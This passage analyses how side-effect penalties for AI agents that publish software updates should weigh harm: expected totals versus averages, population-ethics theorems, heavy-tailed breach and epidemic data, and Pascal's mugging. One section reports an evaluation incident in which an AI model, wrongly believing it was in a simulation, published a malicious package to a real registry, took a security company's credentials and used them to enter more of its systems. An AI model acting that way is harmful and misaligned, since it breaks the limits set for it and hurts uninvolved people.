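The first condition only limits where the principle applies, so a designer has little reason to object to it. It means we can apply the principle without judging whether existing is better or worse for someone than not existing. It also suits most software updates, which don't determine who already uses a package.

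The second condition doesn't rely on expected values, so it applies whatever Bob's attitude to risk is. But a designer could reject its assumption that only the probabilities of Bob's outcomes matter, not which outcome occurs in which state.

One reason to reject it is a concern for equality. In *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber acknowledge that an egalitarian might prefer A because it leaves Ann and Bob equally well off in state 1. But an average penalty doesn't track equality. If Ann lost nothing under either option, A would be the option that treats them unequally in state 1, and the averaging agent would still choose it, because the expected averages would be 3 for A and 4 for B.

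A designer who fears large accidents could also reject the assumption, because Bob's loss is worse if it coincides with Ann's. This is a reason to choose B, since A risks a total loss of 16 hours and the loss under B is never more than 8. Such a designer gives extra weight to harm in states with many victims, whereas averaging gives less weight to harm in states with many users. So a designer may reject the principle for either of these reasons, but neither supports an average penalty.

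Many side-effect penalties already violate the Pareto principle when it is applied to welfare. Suppose that states 1 and 2 are equally likely, and that Bob's welfare will be 10 in state 1 and 0 in state 2 if the agent does nothing, but 1 and 11 if it makes an update. The update improves his prospects, since he would have an even chance of 11 or 1 instead of 10 or 0. But a penalty that gives no credit for gains records a loss of 9 in state 1 and nothing in state 2, whether it adds or averages. A designer who chooses such a penalty has decided to treat losses and gains differently, and would have to apply the Pareto principle to amounts of harm instead. The principle would still rule out choosing A over B.

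Other rules fail this test too. Gustafsson and Spears point out that expected maximin, which takes the welfare of the worst-off person in each state and then the expectation, also favours A. So does a penalty on the largest individual loss in each state. The largest losses are 8 and 2 under A, and 8 and 8 under B, because Ann's loss is still the largest in state 1 after Bob's improvement. The early version of *Be Considerate*, which rewarded the learner according to the agent who would end up worst off, would face this objection if it took expectations in the same way.

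### The ex-ante average

An ex-ante average penalty gives the right answer in this case. Ann's expected loss, given that she uses the package, is 8 hours under both options. Bob's is 5 hours under A and 4 under B, so the average is 6.5 hours under A and 6 under B. But Gustafsson and Spears give a second example where this rule fails in a different way.

The two states are again equally likely, but the choice between options C and D now changes who exists. Under C, Ann and Bob both exist in state 1, each with a welfare of 5, and only Bob exists in state 2, with a welfare of 1. Under D, only Ann exists in state 1, with a welfare of 6, and both exist in state 2, each with a welfare of 2. Each person's harm is 6 minus their welfare.

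| Option | State 1 | State 2 | Average harm in each state | Ex-ante average harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | Ann 1, Bob 1 | Bob 5 | 1 and 5 | 2 |
| D | Ann 0 | Ann 4, Bob 4 | 0 and 4 | 3 |

Under C, Ann's expected harm given that she exists is 1 and Bob's is 3, averaging 2. Under D, the figures are 2 and 4, averaging 3. An agent that minimises the ex-ante average therefore chooses C, although D has the lower average harm in both states. If the agent learned the state before choosing, it would choose D in either case.

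Minimising expected total harm also favours C (3.5 compared with 4), but it avoids this inconsistency. In state 2 the total harm is 5 under C and 8 under D, so an agent that minimises total harm would still prefer C if it knew it was in state 2.

The ex-ante average can fail in this way even if the choice doesn't change who uses the package. Suppose Ann uses it only in state 1 and Bob uses it in both states. The first update makes Bob lose four hours in state 1 and one hour in state 2. The second makes Ann lose three hours in state 1 and harms nobody in state 2. The second does less harm in each state, whether the agent adds or averages the hours lost. But its ex-ante average is 1.5 hours, compared with 1.25 for the first, so the agent publishes the first.

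The rule goes wrong here because it counts Ann's three hours in full, although there is only a 50% chance that she uses the package. To correct this, the rule could multiply each person's expected loss by the probability that they use the package, then add the results to get the expected total.

### Theorems that lead to expected totals

Several theorems derive expected totals from more general principles, building on a 1955 result by the economist John Harsanyi. He assumed that individuals and society all follow expected utility theory, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. He concluded that society must rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities. His theorem assumes that the same people exist in every state, so the later theorems also need a rule for how to treat people who might not exist.

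Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2003), in *Harsanyi's social aggregation theorem*, hold that a person's expected utility is meaningless unless the person is alive in every state. In their example, one person has a utility of 10 in state 1 and 20 in state 2, while another has 12 in state 1 and isn't alive in state 2. They assume there is a fixed utility level c, the critical level, at which adding the second person to state 2 leaves the prospect exactly as good as before. With missing people added at this level, everyone exists in every state, so reasoning like Harsanyi's applies. Together with their other axioms, including impartiality between people, this leads to subtracting c, which is zero or more, from each person's utility and maximising the expected sum.

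For a side-effect penalty, zero harm is the natural value to fill a gap, since a person who doesn't use the package loses nothing. Giving Ann a loss of zero in state 2 changes the expected averages from 5 and 6 to 4.5 and 4, half the expected totals, so the average penalty also favours B. An averager would have to reject assigning that zero, because adding an unharmed person to state 2 halves its average.

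McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020), in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, start from a single ranking of the prospects an individual might face, including prospects with a chance of not existing. They show that, given a few axioms about impartiality and people's interests, this ranking determines society's ranking of all lotteries. Neither ranking has to follow expected utility theory, and some welfare levels may be incomparable with each other or with non-existence. If the individual ranking has an expected-utility form, society ranks lotteries by expected total utility. Their theorem therefore separates how society combines people's interests from how anyone should treat risk.

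In *Foundations of Utilitarianism under Risk and Variable Population*, Spears and Zuber (2021) assume that society maximises the expected value of some quantity and ask what that quantity could be. One of their three answers relies on two principles in addition to basic axioms. The first is that adding someone who is sure to exist, with the same welfare in every state and under every option, should never reverse a ranking of the options. The second is neutrality about risk in the number of people when everyone is equally well off, so that 10 billion lives are exactly as good as an even chance of 5 billion or 15 billion. Maximising expected average welfare satisfies the second principle but violates the first.

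The first principle alone doesn't imply expected totals, because a rule that multiplies people's values also satisfies it. A penalty that doubled with every additional broken program would ignore unaffected users, yet it would treat an even chance of breaking 5 or 15 programs as about sixteen times worse than breaking 10 for certain. A designer who particularly wants to prevent large accidents might like this and reject neutrality. Rejecting neutrality would undermine this argument for expected totals, but it wouldn't support using averages.

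Spears and Zuber also prove a theorem that replaces both principles with the principle that, of two possible people with different levels of welfare, it is better for the one with higher welfare to have the greater chance of existing. Their third theorem is closer to Harsanyi's but uses a weaker principle about respecting individuals' prospects.

The theorem most closely connected to Ann and Bob assumes much less about risk. In *Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber (2023) require only that one option is better than another if its outcome is at least as good in every state and better in some. They combine this with basic axioms and a weakened Pareto principle, which applies only if the same rearrangement of states shows an improvement, or at least no loss, for everyone who is sure to exist.

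An example from the economist Roger Myerson shows why the shared rearrangement matters. Under one option, Ann and Bob both get 1 or both get 0, with even odds. Under another, one gets 1 and the other gets 0, and each is equally likely to get the 1. Each person's prospects are the same under both options, but an egalitarian might prefer the first. A principle applied to each person separately would rule out that preference. The weakened principle allows it, because no single rearrangement of the states turns one option into the other. It still requires preferring B to A in the original example, where Bob is the only person sure to exist.

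The main step of the proof can be explained in terms of harm. Suppose two users lose x and y hours in one state, and two different users lose w and z hours in another, equally likely state. Gustafsson and colleagues' earlier steps imply that adding two people at the critical level, here people who lose nothing, makes the first state neither better nor worse. These can be the same two people who lose w and z in the second state. Since they now exist in both states, the weakened Pareto principle allows their outcomes to be swapped between the states. All four losses then fall in the first state, where the agent can add them up.

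Gustafsson and colleagues point out that maximising expected average welfare is compatible with each of their axioms except the weakened Pareto principle. Someone who favours maximising expected average welfare can therefore avoid their conclusion by rejecting only that principle, but must then accept that an agent may choose A.

These results leave open what the agent should add up. Spears and Zuber, and Gustafsson and colleagues, allow each person's welfare to be transformed before it is added, so a penalty could count one person's eight-hour loss as worse than eight people's one-hour losses. Any transformation that treats larger losses as worse still favours B, because the losses in the two equally likely states are 8, 8 and 2 under A, and 8, 8 and 0 under B.

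They and Blackorby and colleagues also leave open the value of the critical level, a constant for each person. It doesn't affect the ranking of updates that don't change who uses the package, because it changes every update's total by the same amount. If an update did change the number of users, subtracting a positive constant from each person's harm would reward the agent for recruiting users whom it harms only slightly. A designer would therefore have good reason to set the constant to zero.

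Most of the theorems cover only finitely many outcomes. Blackorby and colleagues assume a finite number of states, and Spears and Zuber consider only lotteries with finitely many results. Gustafsson and colleagues assume a finite number of equally likely states in their main theorem. Their earlier draft extends it to other probabilities, but still only for prospects with finitely many outcomes. McCarthy and colleagues describe lotteries more generally, as probability measures over distributions of welfare. Even so, expected totals can't rank two updates if both totals are infinite. A designer could make the problem finite by capping reach at the number of people or machines in the world, but the cap might then largely determine the answer.

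### Replies on behalf of averaging

Averages don't require comparing existence with nonexistence, which is part of their appeal. This gives averagers a reason to reject Blackorby and colleagues' gap-filling. It also helps them answer Thomas's earlier argument, which relied on the principle that two options should be judged the same if everyone who might exist faces the same prospects in both. Gustafsson and Spears observe that, under this principle, the state in which a person like Ann exists doesn't matter as long as her welfare and her chance of existing stay the same, and an averager can object that it does.

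However, the reply doesn't work against the example of Ann and Bob, since Ann exists in the same state with the same welfare under both options. It is also much less appealing in the software case, because if Ann hasn't adopted the package, she still exists and loses nothing. The reply is stronger when an agent's choices create or delete other AI systems, or affect which people are born.

A defender of averaging can also reply that a penalty is a safety device, not a theory of the good. It needs to stop the agent from causing serious damage while leaving the agent useful, which doesn't require ranking every pair of outcomes correctly. Most of the theorems require a complete ranking of populations whose make-up is certain, and one of these also requires neutrality about how many people there will be. A cautious designer may want neither, so the reply is fair against these theorems. It is weaker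 against McCarthy and colleagues, who allow some outcomes to be incomparable.

It is a weaker response to the example itself, because averaging gives less weight to harm when there are many users, which is when an agent can do the most damage. A designer who might be willing to accept some bad choices to keep the penalty on a stable scale could instead divide total harm by a number fixed in advance, such as the expected number of users. This limits the scale without giving some states more weight than others.

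### Users whom the choice doesn't affect

Suppose the designer also counts people who are certain to exist in both states and whom neither update harms. Counting them gives the agent no new information about Ann or Bob, but it can change which option the average penalty favours.

| Unaffected people added | Average penalty for A | Average penalty for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 6 | A |
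| 2 | 2.33 | 2.33 | tie |
| 3 | 1.85 | 1.80 | B |
| 100 | 0.088 | 0.079 | B |

Adding three people is enough to reverse the choice. With none added, state 1 has twice as many people as state 2. With 100 added, it has only 1% more, so Bob's losses count almost equally in both states. The penalty for A is then about 12% higher than for B, close to the 12.5% difference between the expected totals.

Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove a general result of this kind for populations whose make-up is certain. As the unaffected background population grows, ranking populations by average welfare approaches an additive view, which values a population as the sum of separate contributions from its members. Each person's contribution is their welfare minus the average welfare of the background. If we measure harm instead of welfare and nobody in the background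 is harmed, the background average is zero, so the additive view minimises total harm.

Their theorem also says how large a background is sufficient. In terms of harm, let the option with the lower total do harm T₁ to a population of n₁ people, and let the other do harm T₂ to n₂ people. If the background loses nothing, the average penalty agrees with the total once the number of people in the background exceeds

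(n₂T₁ − n₁T₂) / (T₂ − T₁)

In the earlier example, an update can be released to 10 users, where it breaks 2 programs, or to 1,000 users, where it breaks 50. An average penalty favours the larger release if it counts only the recipients. By the formula, the preference switches when the penalty also counts (2,000 − 500)/48, or about 31, people who receive neither release, so with 32 such people it favours the smaller one.

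Tarsney and Thomas find that variable-value views, under which additional lives add less and less value, also approach an additive view, although no single threshold covers all of them. They also find that several egalitarian views approach prioritarianism, an additive view that gives extra weight to people who are worse off. A view that discounts welfare by a constant factor for each step up the ranking from the worst-off person behaves differently. When the background population is large, it often prefers tiny benefits for worse-off people to enormous benefits for people only slightly better off.

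Tarsney and Thomas argue that the real background population is much larger than the present human population, since it may include past people and animals as well as the quintillions of insects and other animals alive at any time. If a penalty counted all of these, averaging and adding would usually rank software updates the same way, but a designer would have to choose to count them. Tarsney and Thomas also warn that agents with non-additive values may be open to a new form of manipulation. If an averaging agent counted registered users, anyone could change its choice between A and B by opening three idle accounts.

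A large background makes the two penalties nearly equivalent only if it is nearly the same size in every state that matters. Suppose there are 2,000 users in state 1 and 1,000 in state 2, and nobody but Ann and Bob loses anything. The expected averages are 0.005 for A and 0.006 for B, so the averaging agent still chooses A.

The background also has to be large compared with the number of people an update might harm. An average penalty favours harming two people for certain over a 1% chance of harming 10,000 only if the background contains at least 203 unaffected users. If the risk is instead a one-in-a-million chance of harming 100 million people, which has the same expected number of people harmed, the background must contain about two million. If the agent can't put a limit on how many people an update might harm, the designer can't be sure that any fixed background is large enough.

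Even when the penalties rank the updates the same way, they can lead to different decisions about whether to publish one. Suppose the task is worth one point and the penalty is one point per hour of average harm. Without a background, the penalties for A and B are 5 and 6 points, so the agent publishes neither. With 100 unaffected users in the background, the penalty for B falls to 0.079 points and the agent publishes it, although the expected loss is still eight hours. To keep the agent as cautious as before, the designer would have to raise the penalty's weight roughly in proportion to the number of people counted.

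## How unevenly harm spreads and how well the number affected can be estimated

An agent that penalises expected total harm has to estimate how many people an update will harm, and an averaging agent needs a limit on that number to know whether its background population is large enough. Both are hard to get. In records of data breaches, blackouts and epidemics, a few events account for much of the harm, so an agent can study a thousand past cases and still be far out about the expected total. (The calculations about software users, and those that extend a published model, don't come from the cited works.)

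### Power laws and infinite means

Statisticians often describe such quantities with a power law. If every event harms at least m people, the chance that an event harms at least x is

P(K ≥ x) = (m/x)^α

The exponent α determines how quickly events become rarer as they get larger. The mean is finite only if α is greater than 1, in which case it equals αm/(α − 1). When α is 1.3, for example, events ten times as large are about 20 times as rare, so each tenfold step up in size adds half as much to the mean as the step before. When α is 0.7, events ten times as large are only about five times as rare, so each step adds twice as much as the one before and the mean is infinite. The variance depends on squared sizes, so it is finite only if α is greater than 2.

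Suppose an update is certain to harm at least one user, and α is 0.7. The median reach is about 2.7 users, but the mean is infinite. If a designer counts any reach above a cap M as M, the expected reach becomes 1 + (M^(1−α) − 1)/(1 − α), or 1 + ln M if α is exactly 1.

| α | Median reach | Mean, capped at one million | Mean, capped at eight billion | Mean without a cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 2,000 | 179,000 | infinite |
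| 0.7 | 2.7 | 208 | 3,100 | infinite |
| 1 | 2 | 14.8 | 23.8 | infinite |
| 1.3 | 1.7 | 4.28 | 4.33 | 4.33 |

When α is 0.7, raising the cap from one million to eight billion makes the expected-total penalty fifteen times larger, even though the two caps differ only in how they treat events that happen less than once in 15,000 updates. A designer who picks a round number for the cap is therefore in effect choosing the size of the penalty. When α is 1.3, the cap has little effect on the penalty.

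The expected average hardly depends on the cap, because an average barely rises once the victims far outnumber the unaffected users. With 100 unaffected users and α at 0.7, it is about 0.085 of one user's loss under either cap, roughly the penalty for harming nine users for certain. So the averaging agent doesn't have to guess the cap, but only because it penalizes a disaster and a far larger one almost equally.

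### Data breaches

Data breaches are a useful comparison for software updates, because investigators often count the identities exposed. In *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of Cyber-Risks*, Maillart and Sornette (2008) analysed 956 breaches reported between 2000 and November 2008, mainly in the United States. The largest may have exposed more than 90 million identities. For breaches of about 70,000 or more identities, they estimated the exponent α at 0.7 ± 0.1 and found no significant difference between businesses, universities, government agencies and medical institutions. They note that the mean is infinite at this exponent unless breach size has an upper limit.

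There may be such a limit. *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy* (Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette, 2015) fitted power laws with a maximum size to 619 breaches of more than 50,000 items each, reported between 2007 and April 2015. Breaches this large made up less than 10% of events but more than 99% of the items exposed. In the simplest model, α is 0.47, the maximum is 152 million items and the average large breach exposes 3.1 million. In the model that fitted best, the maximum grows and α falls over time, reaching 224 million and 0.36 by 2015. The average large breach is then twice as big as in the simplest model, though both models were fitted to the same data.

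The maximum later turned out to be too low. In 2017, Yahoo's parent company announced that an attack in 2013 had compromised all three billion user accounts (DW, *All 3 billion Yahoo users affected by 2013 hack*, 2017). That is 13 times the maximum in the best-fitting model, even though the model covers the period when the attack took place. The number of people affected was smaller, because many people have more than one account. If we raise the maximum to three billion and keep the 2015 exponent, the average size of a large breach rises from about 6 million items to about 32 million.

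Even after a breach, the count can be badly wrong. The first estimate for Yahoo, one billion accounts, was too low. *Hype and heavy tails* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 2016) mentions a breach first reported at 200 million records and later at 3.1 million. Many breaches have no count. Wheatley and colleagues had no size for almost 40% of events, and *Estimating the Social Cost of Corporate Data Breaches* (2026) finds more than 950 breaches without a disclosed count in each year from 2018 to 2021.

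### Power law or log-normal?

Edwards and colleagues disagree with Maillart and Sornette about how breach sizes are distributed. They took 2,253 American breaches from 2005 to September 2015 and tested more than 20 distributions against the whole range of sizes. The log-normal, in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve, was the only one they couldn't reject. They say the power law Maillart and Sornette found by looking only at large breaches is indistinguishable from the tail of a log-normal.

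A log-normal always has a finite mean, so the disagreement seems to be about whether an expected total exists. But the two distributions are very similar over the range of the data. The table compares Maillart and Sornette's power law with the log-normal that Edwards and colleagues fitted to malicious breaches, in which someone deliberately went after the data. The comparison is rough because the two sets of breaches differ.

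| Size reached by a breach of at least 70,000 records | Chance under the power law | Chance under the log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 16% | 23% |
| 10 million | 3.1% | 4.0% |
| 100 million | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| 1 billion | 0.12% | 0.03% |
| 3 billion | 0.06% | 0.008% |

For breaches of up to 100 million records, the probabilities under the two curves differ by a factor of 1.5 at most. At three billion records, a breach is seven times as likely under the power law as under the other curve. The largest breach in the data that Edwards and colleagues used involved 130 million records, so those data could hardly show which curve is right at a billion.

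The same difficulty affects many other subjects. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, tested 24 data sets that others had suggested might follow power laws. They could rule out the power law for seven of them and the log-normal for only one. Samples of 100 that they drew from a power law, a log-normal and an exponential distribution all looked roughly straight on the logarithmic plots that researchers had often used to identify power laws. They warn that curves which fit the data equally well can give enormously different predictions for rare, large events.

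The log-normal has a finite mean, but that mean is still hard to estimate. Edwards and colleagues give a median of 3,141 records for malicious breaches. Their fitted parameters imply a mean of about 680,000, more than 200 times as large. Half of that mean comes from breaches of more than about 147 million records, which the model predicts once in every 1,900 malicious breaches. None of the 781 malicious breaches in the data was that large. About 94% of the mean comes from breaches of more than a million records, where Edwards and colleagues say the log-normal doesn't fit exactly.

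Their 95% confidence interval for the median runs from about 2,500 to 3,950 records. With the median held fixed, varying the spread across its confidence interval moves the mean from about 400,000 to 1.2 million. An agent could therefore know the median breach size quite well and still be unsure of the mean by a factor of three, even if it were certain that the log-normal was correct.

It is easy to use the median by mistake when estimating a total. *Estimating the Social Cost of Corporate Data Breaches* checks its allowance for undisclosed breaches by multiplying 1,062 of them by the medians from Edwards and colleagues. If all the breaches were malicious, the median gives about 3.3 million records, while the mean gives about 720 million. The paper calls its approach a conservative lower bound, and breaches with no disclosed count may well be smaller than others. But an agent that multiplied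 the number of updates by their median reach would make the same mistake and greatly underestimate the total.

Studies of money lost to cyber incidents also leave it unclear whether the mean is finite. According to *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024), published estimates of α for cyber losses lie between 0.6 and 0.7, which implies an infinite mean. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) also finds an infinite mean, though less clearly for some types of incident. But *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022), a study of cyber-crime complaints, finds a finite mean and an infinite variance.

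The tail exponent for money can also differ from the one for people. In one cost model that Edwards and colleagues use, the cost of a breach grows with the 0.76 power of the number of records, so an α of 0.7 for records becomes 0.92 for cost, which is less extreme but still below 1. Similarly, a penalty on lost hours could have a lighter tail than a count of users if each person loses fewer hours in large incidents.

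### Blackouts, epidemics and software packages

Blackouts look less extreme. Clauset and colleagues analysed the number of customers affected in 211 American blackouts between 1984 and 2002. The average was about 254,000 and the largest was 7.5 million. They fitted a power law to the 59 blackouts that affected roughly 230,000 customers or more, and found an exponent of 2.3 for the probability density. That exponent is one higher than α as defined here, so α is 1.3, which implies a finite mean and an infinite variance.

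However, the margin of error on that exponent is 0.3. The average number of customers affected by a blackout above the threshold is about one million if α is 1.3, about 610,000 if α is 1.6, and infinite if α is 1.0. Again, the data don't distinguish the power law from a log-normal.

For epidemics, the dispute is whether α is below 1. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, applied extreme value theory, the statistics of very large observations, to deaths in past epidemics. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, says their analysis puts α clearly below 1, and argues that nobody should base risk management on an expected average in such cases. Since an epidemic can't kill more people than exist, Cirillo and Taleb treat the risk as large but finite.

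*Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (Corral, 2020) shows that the evidence for an infinite mean is weaker than it looks. One common test divides the largest observation by the sum of all observations. If the mean is finite, this ratio falls to zero as the number of observations grows, so a ratio that stays high suggests an infinite mean. Corral fitted a truncated log-normal, which has a finite mean, to the same epidemic data and found that the ratio can still fall very slowly. A high ratio in a short record therefore can't establish that the mean is infinite. It does show that one event dominates the record, which may be almost as bad for an agent trying to estimate the mean.

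Taleb also points out that the number of deaths can have an infinite mean even when the growth rate of an epidemic varies only moderately. The same reasoning applies to faults that spread from one program to another. Suppose a fault reaches e^(rt) programs after t days, and the agent's uncertainty about the daily growth rate r follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 10%. The chance that the fault reaches at least x programs is then x^(−10/t), a power law with α = 10/t. The mean is finite after a week, when α is 1.43, but infinite after two weeks, when α is 0.71. The expected harm in this example therefore depends on how soon somebody stops the fault.

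For software packages, the best evidence is about how many other packages rely on a given package. *Small World with High Risks* (2019) studied npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages, and concluded that faulty or malicious code in a single package may affect thousands of others. Compromising a single maintainer's account could also do a great deal of damage. An agent could reduce its uncertainty by looking up these dependencies before publishing an update. But a package that relies on another may have one user or millions, and private programs don't appear in the registry.

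Researchers on both sides attribute the uneven sizes of breaches partly to the uneven sizes of organisations. Maillart and Sornette infer that once an attacker has broken in, causing a large loss takes little more effort than causing a small one, so the size of the organisation limits the damage. Edwards and colleagues speculate that breaches grow with the companies that hold the records, although a preliminary check on American universities found no significant correlation between enrolment and breach size.

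Total and average harm rank updates the same way if each update breaks a fixed share of users' programs. This holds however heavy the tail is, as long as some cap keeps the total finite. To choose between totals and averages, an agent therefore has to know why past incidents were large as well as how large they were.

### Estimating the mean from past cases

Suppose an agent has records of 1,000 past updates, all with α at 0.7 and a cap of eight billion. The true expected reach is about 3,100. The average of the records would typically be about 80, and it would be below 3,100 in about 97 out of 100 such sets of records. In the other three, one or two disasters would push it far too high. The sample mean is still unbiased, because the rare overestimates are large enough to offset the underestimates, but an agent with only one set of records would very likely underestimate the expected reach.

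The estimate improves very slowly with more data. The agent would need about 120 million records to bring the standard error down to 10% of the mean, or about 220,000 if the true cap were one million.

A designer could use an estimator that copes better with extreme values, such as median-of-means, which splits the records into groups, averages each group and takes the median of those averages. If the variance is finite, large errors are about as unlikely as they would be with data that had no extreme values. If the mean is finite but the variance isn't, the guarantee is much weaker. With α at 1.3, halving the error bound takes about 20 times as many records, compared with four times as many when the variance is finite. If α is 1 or below and the number affected has no cap, there is no finite mean to estimate.

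A cap makes the mean and variance finite, so the guarantee applies again, but only for enormous numbers of records. If the agent splits its 1,000 records into 20 groups of 50, the median of the group averages will typically be about 20. That is even further from 3,100 than the ordinary average, because most groups contain no disaster and the few that do have little effect on the median. Truncated estimators, which discard or shrink observations above a threshold, have the same drawback, and their guarantees also require a known bound on the variance or a lower moment. These methods work well when extreme values would distort an estimate, but here the extreme values account for most of what the agent is trying to measure.

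This gives averages a practical advantage. In the example with 100 unaffected users, average harm always lies between zero and one user's loss, so 1,000 records are enough to estimate its expected value of 0.085 with a standard error below 0.01. The agent would need to know how many users there were in each past case, but it wouldn't need to have seen a disaster. Designers who want penalties that engineers can check against data therefore have a reason to prefer averages. But the estimate is reliable because average harm is insensitive to scale, and for the same reason, penalizing it won't keep the agent from taking the largest risks, however precise the estimate is.

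A designer can also test the agent's forecasts without estimating a mean. For example, before each release, the agent could state a number of affected users that it expects to be exceeded only one time in ten. If the forecasts are accurate, about ten of 100 releases should exceed their stated number. The test works for any α and would detect an agent that habitually underestimated its reach. It wouldn't detect errors about events that happen once in 15,000 releases, which can account for a large part of the expected total.

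### Choosing the lowest estimate

Estimation errors do more damage when the agent uses the estimates to choose. An agent that compares several updates and publishes the one with the lowest estimated penalty will tend to pick one whose penalty it has underestimated. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, and it occurs even if every estimate is unbiased. Suppose ten updates would each do 100 hours of expected harm, and the agent's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 30 hours. On average, the lowest of the ten estimates will be about 54 hours, so the update the agent picks will look unusually safe even though all ten have the same expected harm.

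Heavy tails make this worse, because the updates that look safest may be the most dangerous. In the earlier example, the agent chooses between harming two users for certain and a 1% chance of harming 10,000. If it judges the risky update by 50 similar cases, there is a 61% chance that none of them went wrong, in which case it would estimate the harm at zero and publish the update. If it had ten risky updates, each with its own 50 cases, it would almost certainly find at least one for which no case went wrong.

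The usual remedy is to combine each record with a prior, an estimate of how often such updates go wrong in general. Suppose the agent's general knowledge is worth 100 cases, one of which was a disaster. Fifty cases without a disaster then lower its estimate of the risk from 1 in 100 to 1 in 150. The expected number of people affected is 67, so the agent correctly chooses the option that harms two.

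This corrects the bias on average, provided the prior fits the updates the agent faces. But the example also assumes that the agent knows a disaster would harm 10,000 people. With α near 0.7, the agent would also need a prior for the size of disasters, and the largest sizes in that prior would affect the answer as much as the cap did earlier.

### A package that ran on 15 systems

A recent incident shows another way an agent can misjudge the reach of its actions. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which one of its models had to break into a fictional company's systems. The model had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access. It published a malicious software package on a real public registry, where the package stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real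 systems. One belonged to a security company that the model didn't know existed. The package sent back that company's credentials, and the model used them to get into more of the company's systems.

Early in the run, the model reasoned that publishing the package would be a real attack if this were the real internet. It then persuaded itself that everything was simulated, and it took the first automated installations to be part of the exercise. Anthropic discovered this only when it reviewed old test runs in July 2026.

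No estimate of α would have helped the model, because its mistake was about whether there was anyone to harm. An expected-total penalty can account for this uncertainty by multiplying the probability that the systems are real by the expected harm if they are. If the model had assigned a 1% probability to the systems being real and expected 1,000 installations if they were, the expected reach would have been ten installations. But if a model assigns zero probability to the systems being real, the penalty is zero under any rule.

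The figure of 15 is also a poor guide to what a well-informed agent should have expected. It is a single observation from a distribution that may be very uneven. It counts machines instead of people, and at least one of those machines was an automated scanner. It also depended on how quickly the registry's security systems removed the package.

That removal suggests a partial solution: limit the reach in advance so that nobody has to estimate it so precisely. If an agent first releases an ordinary update to 1,000 users, the expected reach of that stage with α at 0.7 is about 24, whether the eventual cap is one million or eight billion. The size of the release then sets the limit, so the designer doesn't have to guess it. This limit holds only if the fault can't spread beyond those 1,000 users and the agent waits long enough for those users to notice it.

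## Small chances of harming vast populations

If a fault can spread beyond the first users of a staged release, an expected-total penalty may depend mostly on very unlikely outcomes, because a large enough number of victims makes the expected harm large however small the probability.

*Tiny probabilities of great value* defines fanaticism about benefits as the view that, for any finite benefit and any probability above zero, a chance of some larger benefit at that probability is better than the smaller benefit for certain. Similarly, a penalty is fanatical if, for any certain harm and any probability above zero, some larger harm at that probability gets a higher penalty than the certain one. An expected-total penalty is fanatical unless the number of people harmed and the loss to each both have upper limits.

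Suppose an agent can take one of three actions, and everyone harmed loses the same amount. (These actions and the later calculations about penalties don't come from the cited works.)

| Action | Chance of harm | People harmed | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | certain | 100 | 100 |
| Q | 1% | 1 million | 10,000 |
| R | one in a billion | 10¹⁵ | 1,000,000 |

An agent that minimises the expected total will harm 100 people for certain to avoid R. If it made this choice a million times, it would harm 100 million people, although choosing R every time would have had only about a 0.1% chance of causing any harm.

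R could harm 10¹⁵ people only if the penalty counts more than the eight billion now alive, for example by including future generations or simulated minds. If the designer counts only living people, R's expected total falls to 8 and the agent chooses R over P.

It is hard to reject fanaticism without rejecting something more plausible. A sequence of 197 small changes leads from P to R, each cutting the chance of harm by 10% and raising the number of people harmed by about 16%. A designer who thinks every change makes the action worse must conclude that R is worse than P, unless "worse than" is not transitive. *Tiny probabilities of great value* makes the same argument with a devil who offers a dying person ten times as many years of life in return for a 0.1% lower chance of getting them. Each trade looks attractive, but after 50,000 of them the chance of survival is less than one in 10²¹.

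### A limited reward and an unlimited penalty

Armstrong and Levinstein limit the task score u but not the impact R in the general form U = u − μR. Suppose a designer replaces their R with the expected number of people harmed, lets u range from 0 to 1, and gives doing nothing a total score of 0. An action with a probability p of harming N people then scores at most 1 − μpN. If μpN is greater than 1, the agent will prefer doing nothing to taking that action, however well the action would complete the task.

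With μ = 0.001, the agent never accepts an expected harm of more than 1,000 people. The penalty for P is 0.1 points, so the agent might still do it for a valuable task, but the penalty is 10 points for Q and 1,000 for R. If R could harm only the eight billion people now alive, its penalty would be 0.008 points, and the agent would take that risk for almost any task.

The limit on u also protects the agent from bribes, because no promise of success at its task can be worth more than one point. But R has no limit, so the prospect of a large enough penalty can still stop the agent from acting.

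Remote risks also make μ hard to set. Armstrong and Levinstein consider starting with a μ so large that the agent does nothing and lowering it until the agent does something useful. They warn that the agent may go straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. Suppose that every action the agent could take, even correcting a spelling mistake, carries a one-in-a-billion chance of harming 10¹⁵ people. The agent will then do nothing until μ falls below one in a million. At that point, the penalty for harming 10,000 people for certain is less than 0.01 points, so the agent would do it for a 1% improvement in its task score.

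### Pascal's mugging

In the best-known version of this problem, Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows stand for repeated exponentiation, and even 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents more than seven trillion layers high. Most people would dismiss the threat, but Yudkowsky worried that an AI built to calculate expected utilities might not.

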